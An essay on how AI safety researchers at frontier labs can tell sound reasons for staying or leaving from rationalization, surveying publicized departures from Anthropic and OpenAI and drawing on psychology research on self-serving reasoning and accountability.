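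A single short sentence is weak evidence of contempt. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its competitive position, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, since later training and safeguards also matter. But he has other grounds for thinking that rivals now share Anthropic's worries. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it.

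Other events that autumn support the distrust of OpenAI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. They say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. If the employees are right, Anthropic staff have a good reason to distrust OpenAI, even if that distrust also makes it easier for them to justify staying.

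Zarkesh's circumstances could also have biased his change of mind. He spent three months talking to people at other labs, who have their own reasons to make a good impression, and he no longer works for a company whose case for itself depends on thinking badly of them. According to IT之家, he considers Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI historically understandable and used to be frightened by OpenAI's carelessness, but now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. He may have corrected a bias, or he may have picked up the opinions of the people he was talking to, as he once picked up those of his colleagues.

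His confession is evidence against his own past judgment, and people don't usually enjoy making such admissions. But this one is also comforting, because it explains two years of work he now regrets without making him a bad person, and lets him think he finally sees clearly. He also can't directly observe what caused his old beliefs. He can report that a kinder view of OpenAI would have made him uncomfortable, which is good evidence that he had a motive, but it's harder for him to know how much that motive changed his opinion.

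### Benton and Sharma

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time as Zarkesh to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his own departure two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He agrees with Coxon about the danger, and had already left the company when he called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

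He doesn't say why he joined Anthropic or call his old reasons mistaken. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the systems they are building. He says safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

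Benton changed his mind by asking where his own work would help most. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He thinks independent assessors can help outsiders see more, and that even holding progress at today's pace might be a win. Marks justifies staying at Anthropic by the same test, the good his own work can do. Both could be right, since Marks can run experiments that need a lab's computing power while Benton checks what labs tell the public.

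Benton's new job at METR also gives him an interest to protect. METR's work matters more if the labs can't be relied on to police themselves, so he now has a professional reason to think they can't. He would also learn little there if the companies refused to let METR look closely.

Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 attracted far more attention than the content of his letter justified. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* says he joined the company in 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since it was formed in early 2025. He had moved to San Francisco after his doctorate because he wanted to contribute to AI safety. He wrote in his letter, "I've achieved what I wanted to here," a line quoted in flyingpenguin's scornful blog post *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*.

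His reason for joining Anthropic seems to have held up. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes his list of achievements, which includes research on why models flatter their users and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic put into use. But he also wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He had noticed how hard it is to live by one's values, both in himself and in society at large, and he named no decision that he thought was wrong. He planned to study poetry and practise "courageous speech".

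Sharma later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic*, published under the name mrinank, that he had only wanted to say goodbye before a quiet period and hadn't expected so many people to read his letter. The letter is too vague to help anyone judge whether staying would have been a mistake.

### People who left OpenAI

On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and others thought they could do better research elsewhere. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary, argues that they knew about the risks before they joined, and that what changed was their trust in the companies and their leaders.

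Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight, worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He says he repeatedly heard people there and at Anthropic argue that their company should gain power and become a serious player, then use that power and its credibility to do good, for example by supporting sensible regulation. Kokotajlo compares this to running up a moral debt. The company does the risky thing now and is supposed to make up for it later with good deeds, which it can keep postponing as long as it has a competitor. A safety researcher who saves her influence for a better moment has the same problem, but a company that does so also makes the technology more dangerous while it waits.

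He tried to change OpenAI from inside. In Huxiu's summary, he says its leaders were good at hearing everyone out, agreeing, and then doing nothing. He gave the New York Times a similar account in 2024, so he didn't invent it for the later interview. He wrote in his farewell email to colleagues, which the Times quoted, that OpenAI was "rushing forward regardless and rationalizing our actions". "Our" includes him, but he was describing the company's conduct and didn't say which of his own reasons he had come to reject.

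Kokotajlo risked his shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left, though he kept them in the end. One researcher also told him that he was now nobody, and asked who would protect him. Coxon told the magazine that staying at a lab can be a way to cope with feeling powerless, since employees can at least watch the next model being trained. Someone who stays for that reason may mistake this access for influence.

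William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, finally on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he used to ask himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme, which planned carefully for failure, or the *Titanic*, whose builders thought it safe and didn't provide enough lifeboats. He came to think it was the *Titanic*. In September 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI", meaning AI that matches humans at most work. He had watched how OpenAI made decisions and concluded that it put products first, though he doesn't seem to think his original hope was foolish.

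Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed the June 2024 letter on the right to warn the public. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes the signatories as current and former employees, so some people who hadn't resigned made similar criticisms, either by name or anonymously.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 after six years. He wrote at the time that he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish, and that he had done much of what he set out to do there. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He later founded AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, and told New York Magazine that a company shouldn't mark its own homework. Like Benton, he found work outside the lab that he thought more useful, but didn't decide that his old job had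 been a mistake.

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities, and left a month after Brundage. In January 2025 he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He argued that even a lab that truly wants to be responsible can't stop others from cutting corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. This directly challenges the careful-lab argument, though Adler didn't say whether that argument had been his own reason for staying.

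Huxiu also describes three less familiar cases, including that of Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. He says OpenAI dwelt on AI's enormous benefits and therefore needed to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic dwelt on the risks and needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Wu made this claim to Huxiu weeks before Zarkesh published a similar one, and Coxon had mentioned Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI earlier still. All three are former Anthropic employees who noticed the same habit, but Zarkesh may have read what the other two had said, so his agreement adds less than an independent account would.

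Pamela Mishkin, who led a team of economists at OpenAI, thinks debates about AI safety neglect how painfully AI may change people's working lives. David Robinson, whose account comes from an essay in The Atlantic and not from the interviews, spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model releases. He thinks companies like OpenAI should be run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider such a fundamental change, a rush similar to the one Feynman recalled at Los Alamos.

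### How many now call their own reasoning self-serving

These eleven people, counting Coxon, fall into rough groups according to what they say changed.

| What changed | Former staff | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A fair bet failed | Kokotajlo, Adler | 2 |
| They learned something about the company | Saunders, Robinson, Wu, Coxon | 4 |
| They now see their own reasoning as self-serving | Zarkesh | 1 |
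| They found better work elsewhere, or gave no clear reason | Benton, Brundage, Mishkin, Sharma | 4 |

Several of the eleven could fit in a different group. Kokotajlo reasonably hoped to influence OpenAI and did not succeed, but in trying he also learned what its leaders were like. Adler's placement is a guess, because he wrote about the AI race and said very little about his own reasons. Wu describes self-serving reasoning at two companies without clearly including himself. Even if Wu and Kokotajlo both moved into Zarkesh's group, it would contain only three of the eleven.

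Self-serving reasoning could still be common despite the low number, because people who reason that way usually don't notice. But the number does suggest that critics go too far when they treat every resignation as proof that the arguments for staying are excuses. Most of these people left because of what they saw or because another job looked better. A colleague who saw different things, or had no such job to go to, could have stayed and honestly believed those arguments.

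Coxon told New York Magazine that he made up his mind after discussing Anthropic's plans for the next year with its head of research. He learned that some of the people involved no longer expected regulation in time, let alone an international agreement. He had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

### Who speaks and what they can say

Public accounts overrepresent dramatic departures. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people leave a lab. Twenty of them have lost faith in it, and half of those publish their reasons. The other 80 leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a sick parent, and one in twenty of them publishes. Readers will then see 14 accounts, 10 of which (71%) describe a loss of faith, though only 20% of those who left felt it. VKTR mentions two researchers who announced that they were leaving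 Anthropic to "start something new", but nobody cites such departures as evidence in the debate over staying.

People who left in distress may also stay silent. Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI because he had refused to sign its exit agreement, but former staff usually still have a duty of confidentiality. Sharma's vagueness might come from such a duty, from tact, or from having nothing specific to report.

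Former staff may also misremember why they left. Kokotajlo wrote his email and Brundage his announcement when they left, so later events can't have influenced either one. Zarkesh wrote his letter after three months of conversations that he says greatly strengthened his doubts, so a diary from his last weeks at Anthropic would be better evidence of why he left.

People who leave also have a difficult choice to defend, and speaking in public makes it harder to reconsider. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council in October. Coxon would find it hard to return to a lab the following spring without explaining himself to the people who had heard him. The three employees whom OpenAI fired didn't choose to leave, so they have no such decision to justify, but they may have a grievance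 and want to clear their names.

### People who moved or stayed

Benton left Anthropic for an independent organisation, but some people have moved in the opposite direction. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic after about seven years of being paid to investigate his questions about AI, a time he calls a privilege. Both gave something up and both have thought hard about the danger. Because they made opposite choices, their sacrifices do not prove whether safety researchers should work at Anthropic.

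Staff have moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in both directions. Leike and Wu left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. According to VKTR, Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, went to OpenAI. Someone who thinks Anthropic is much more careful could still defend his move, because a less careful lab may have more need of a good safety researcher. This inside-influence argument may well favor joining the worst company, which conflicts with the careful-lab argument for joining the best one.

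Many who have stayed have doubts similar to those of people who left. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Staff at both companies feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning. Some wanted all new training to stop, while others were confident that people would always be able to control AI.

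Hubinger managed Benton at Anthropic, and the two agree about how bad the risk is. Hubinger stayed to look for a way to align superintelligence, while Benton left to help outsiders see what the labs are doing. Benton vouches for Hubinger's sincerity, and neither has accused the other of fooling himself.

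## How to tell a sound reason from a rationalization

Hubinger and Benton couldn't settle their disagreement by examining their own motives, because people who have fooled themselves feel as sincere as people who haven't. A better approach is to ask what would change a person's mind and then see whether it does. A safety researcher can ask six questions of this kind about her reasons for staying. She may find that a reason isn't what keeps her in the job, that it isn't a good reason, or both.

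### Writing down what would make her leave

One test is whether an employee wrote down in advance what would make her leave, and what she did when it happened. If she stays because her company is careful, she should be able to describe conduct that would show it isn't. Writing this down early keeps her from later adjusting her standard to fit whatever the company has done. A physicist who had written in 1943 that he would leave Los Alamos if Germany had no bomb project would have found it harder to forget, as Feynman did, why he was there.

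The note should name something other people can observe and a date for checking it. "I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety" is useless because she would decide for herself whether that had happened. "I'll leave if the company releases a model that failed its own tests for deception" is much better.

A researcher who sets a condition for leaving can still cheat by choosing one that will never be met. If the condition is met but circumstances have changed so much that she is right to stay, she should write down her new reason with a new condition, and record that the old reason failed. Review dates can also slip. One Anthropic researcher, who had moved from the nonprofit Redwood Research, publicly reviewed his decision after a year, which few people do. He also posted an update, slightly late by his own account, saying that he would continue his projects for at least two to four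 more months before reconsidering. That may well be sensible, but a second or third extension would be harder to defend.

### Changing the company or the salary

A safety staff member at Anthropic can test her argument for staying by writing it out, replacing "Anthropic" with "OpenAI", and asking whether she would accept it from someone who works there. If she wouldn't, she should be able to name a difference between the companies that outsiders can check.

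A researcher can test her reason for staying by asking whether she would accept it from someone at a rival lab. The test works best on the argument that she can influence her lab from inside, which should apply at least as well at a careless lab. It can mislead when her argument is that her lab is more careful than its rivals. That can't be true of every lab, so she may be right to accept the argument about her own lab and reject it about another. She may also be too generous to a rival's staff, since excusing them helps to excuse her.

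A safety researcher can test her argument for staying by imagining the same work at a university salary and without shares, then asking separately whether she would still believe the argument and whether she would still take the job. A parent with a large mortgage might have to refuse the job while sincerely believing that the work saves lives. But if the argument itself seems weaker at the lower salary, her pay has probably been part of why she believed it.

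People are poor judges of what influences them, as the survey of medical residents and drug companies suggested, so her answer is only weak evidence. What she wrote about the company before it offered her a job is better evidence than what she imagines now.

### Predictions and changing reasons

One way to test a staff member's reason for staying is to check whether it makes predictions that could fail. "The company will use my method on its next frontier model" could turn out false, while "My work lowers the risk" fits almost anything that might happen. Suppose she gives five predictions of the first kind an 80% chance each, and only two come true. If her estimates were right and the predictions were independent, two or fewer would come true only about 6% of the time, so she has probably been overestimating her influence.

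She can spoil this test by predicting things that were going to happen anyway. And no prediction can show what would have happened without her, which is the most important question.

A staff member may be rationalizing her decision to stay if she has kept the same conclusion while her reasons changed. The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe this pattern in a reply to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020). In their example, a cashier gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he shouldn't sell newspapers if he can't count, and that he once sold her a damp one, so she may keep the money. If a friend refutes these reasons, Dana will find others, because her real motive is to keep the $20. When a person argues honestly, her belief depends on the reasons she gives, so others can change her mind by refuting them.

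One change of reason is weak evidence of rationalization, but repeated changes are stronger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sincere researcher would still stay 40% of the time after losing her main reason, because she had other good ones, and that a rationalizing researcher would stay 95% of the time. An outsider who initially thought a researcher equally likely to be either should put the chance of rationalization at 70% after she stays once, and at 93% after she has lost three main reasons in turn and stayed each time. This assumes that a sincere researcher is no more likely to leave after losing her third reason than after losing her first.

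To make the comparison fair, she should list all her reasons at the start and say how much each one matters. Someone who began with four good reasons and has lost one isn't inventing excuses when she mentions the other three.

### Asking informed people with no stake

A safety employee can test her argument for staying by asking people who know the field but have no stake in the answer whether they find it persuasive. They should own no shares in the company, and ideally they shouldn't be her friends or compete with her employer. She shouldn't tell them which conclusion she hopes for.

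A staff member who wants to test her reasons for staying will have trouble finding advisers with no stake in her decision, and those she finds often lack inside knowledge. She can also keep asking until somebody agrees with her. If each of five advisers independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. She should therefore choose her advisers before she knows their opinions, and count all of their answers.

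### What research says about these remedies

Research supports some of this advice. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were led to consider the opposite possibility, either by direct instruction or by materials that made it more noticeable. Both ways of getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

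Listing counterarguments may help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just heard. In a real-world setting, experts' estimates drifted less when they listed arguments against the number. Similarly, in the mock lawsuits, listing the weaknesses of one's own case helped more than a warning about bias did. A safety researcher uses a version of this method when she imagines her argument coming from a rival's employee.

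Whether answering to other people helps a staff member depends on who they are and when she talks to them. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four controversies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

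In experiments where people had to justify their views to an audience, those who knew the audience's views shifted their own toward them. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. Once people had committed to a position, they put most of their effort into defending it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reached a similar conclusion in their 1999 review of this research. A researcher who wants real criticism is therefore better off consulting someone whose opinion she doesn't know, before she decides.

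The Association for Psychological Science quotes researchers who wrote in The Atlantic that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, with agency staff as participants. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what their colleagues or clients would accept over what was most accurate. A safety researcher who reports to a manager with a launch date to meet could easily do the same. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss holding intelligence analysts accountable for how they reasoned or for how events turned out. Judging the reasoning seems fairer for safety staff, since a reckless release may happen to do no harm.

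The evidence for writing down exit conditions is the weakest. No study seems to have tested whether people who write them down leave jobs more readily when the conditions are met. The practice could even backfire, since the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that a researcher who publicly commits to the view that her company is careful may then work harder to defend that view. Committing to a condition for leaving seems safer than committing to an opinion of the company, but nobody has shown that this avoids the problem.

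### Cushman's case for rationalization

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks rationalization can be useful. In his account, people often come to believe the reasons they invent for what they have already done. This can help them because instincts, habits and social norms also guide behaviour and can contain information that nobody has put into words. He imagines an infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct and then concludes that heights are dangerous. That belief didn't cause the movement, but it is true, and the child can use it where instinct is no help.

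In his reply, Wim De Neys cites evidence that people who solve a trick arithmetic problem at once often can't explain their correct answer until they have thought about it, but that their later explanation is also correct. A safety researcher might likewise stay at her lab out of habit, ask herself why, and then realise that her managers have acted on most of her warnings.

How much a lab employee can infer from a habit depends largely on what trained it. Infants evolved to avoid ledges because falls kill. People at work learn to repeat whatever brings pay, praise and pleasant company, so a researcher can infer much more from her habit of going to work about what the job does for her than about what it does for the world, of which it is little evidence.

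Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman had missed the usual kind of rationalization, which is selfish and often comes before the act, as Dana's did. The psychologist Jesse Graham warned that groups rationalize too, and that a shared moral story can hold a group together at the expense of the truth. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that rationalization may help just by ending hesitation, whether or not the resulting belief is true. A researcher may well get more done once she stops agonising, even if she shouldn't be doing the work.

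Cushman now distinguishes "self-serving" rationalization, which generally makes reasoning worse, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves it. He concedes that critics have raised important doubts about whether the second kind occurs.

Another critic, Stafford (2020), doubts in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* that either kind is powerful. In one of Cushman's main examples, people who believed they had chosen a holiday destination changed their ratings by only about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Even Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment moved opinions by only about 13% of the scale. Cushman answered that the effects should be small because experimenters deliberately use arbitrary choices, from which people have little to learn. That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves his own theory without strong evidence. The findings are also a reason for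 caution in accusing lab staff of rationalizing, because experiments have mostly produced small changes of opinion and seldom a complete reversal.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith stated the objections to his own decision at length in his essay. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to justify a job he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. Another reader, who claimed no personal stake, replied that Carlsmith and the critic simply disagreed about how strong the objections and the answers to them were. This reader was inclined to side with Carlsmith.

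The reply is fair, because a person can state strong objections and still sincerely judge that other considerations outweigh them. Someone who only wanted to comfort himself would have found it easier to leave the objections out. Applying the six questions gives a more detailed verdict.

| Question | Result for Carlsmith's essay |
|---|---|
| Did he write down what would make him leave? | Partly passes |
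| Would he accept the argument from a rival's employee? | Passes |
| Would he hold it on an ordinary salary? | Only he could say |
| Does it make predictions that could fail? | Mostly fails |
| Has the conclusion outlived its reasons? | Only time can settle it |
| Do informed people with no stake agree? | Divided |

He gave one fairly clear condition for leaving, the loss of his freedom to do the public writing he wanted. He also hoped that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he would "simply admit that I messed up" and go. But he named no action by Anthropic that would make him leave. In 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause, readers couldn't tell from his essay whether he ought to reconsider.

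He does well on the question about rivals, because he approves of safety researchers working at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic. His plan to keep his spending low is a good precaution, but he didn't say whether he would have taken the job at his old salary.

Carlsmith's predictions are the weakest part of his reasoning. He expected to "learn a ton", which would be true of almost any new job. His prediction that confidential information wouldn't restrict his writing about AI risk much is more useful, because readers could check it by comparing what he published before and after he joined. He predicted nothing measurable about how his work would change Claude or lower the risk.

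The essay also contains several fallback arguments. If writing Claude's specification didn't suit him, he might do other work at Anthropic, and if Anthropic turned out to do harm overall, he might still be right to work there. He published these arguments together and in advance, so he didn't invent them to replace reasons that had failed, though a critic could still object that no single failure would overturn his conclusion. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, a talk he gave at Yale Law School in March 2026, Carlsmith (2026) reported that he had helped write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. His main reason for joining therefore still held after the first few months. The critic will have a better case if Carlsmith is still there in 2030 for reasons that appear nowhere in the essay.

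When the critic counted the votes, 16 readers had disagreed with his comment and three had agreed. Carlsmith's essay had also drawn more disagreement than agreement, by six votes to three. The voters were anonymous and may have included lab staff. Another reader suggested that some of them objected to the accusation of rationalizing, not just to the criticism of the job.

The critic's best point, made later in the exchange, was that Carlsmith could do more good by opposing the labs, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. The critic complained that the essay ignored this, though Carlsmith had discussed whether people who want capability restraint should work outside the labs. Carlsmith said that much of his uncertainty lay in how Anthropic compared with his own alternatives, but he declined to explain how he had compared them. He may have had private reasons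 for this, but outsiders therefore can't check the comparison on which his decision most depends. Neither the charge of self-deception nor his claim that Anthropic was the best place for him has been proven.

### Applying the questions to a decision to leave

Benton's move to METR gives equally mixed results. His reason was that he could do more good there, so he ought to accept the same argument from a METR researcher who leaves for Anthropic. Leaving often means less money and more praise, so the salary question becomes whether he would have left if nobody had noticed. He left before Coxon resigned, so the attention Coxon attracted can't have been his motive.

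Benton does less well on predictions. He expects much worse incidents than the Hugging Face attack if progress continues at its present pace and the industry doesn't put more weight on safety, but he gives no date, so a year without such incidents wouldn't count against his prediction. He could instead predict that by the end of 2027 a lab will delay or change a release because of METR's work. He could also write down what would persuade him to return to a lab, such as METR failing to get useful access by then. Otherwise, he could treat every lab's refusal to give access as further proof that outsiders need to watch it, and never ask whether he was achieving anything.

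### What labs, funders and friends can do

A researcher who can't afford to leave has a strong motive to avoid concluding that she should. Labs could remove some of that pressure. If Anthropic's shares had vested monthly from the start, someone in Coxon's position would have kept four months' worth instead of nothing. A lab could also promise several months' pay to any safety researcher who resigns, without requiring her not to criticise the company. It should pay her whatever her reason for leaving, since otherwise people would have an incentive to describe an ordinary career move as a protest.

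Labs could let staff consult outside advisers in confidence, because a researcher may currently be unable to explain her real worry to anyone but her colleagues. The advisers should own no shares in the lab, keep their opinions to themselves at first, and meet her before she has made up her mind.

Letting staff object openly might also help. In another reply to Cushman, Kristin Laurin and William Jettinghoff suggest that people may defend unfair systems partly to explain their own failure to resist them. They predict that someone who protests, even unsuccessfully, will feel less need to defend the system. If that holds at labs, a researcher who formally opposed a release may judge her company more honestly afterwards, even if she lost the argument.

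Funders could offer grants to people between jobs, but they shouldn't require recipients to criticise their old employers, because that would only give them a different belief to defend. Savings can also support people between jobs, with no conditions attached. A researcher who spends $8,000 a month and might need a year to find other work should keep at least $96,000 that doesn't depend on her company's share price. If her spending rises to $20,000 a month, she needs $240,000 to be as free to leave.

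A staff member who has written down what would make her leave can give a copy to a friend. When the date for her decision comes, the friend should read it to her before asking what she has decided, and he shouldn't tell her which answer he hopes for.
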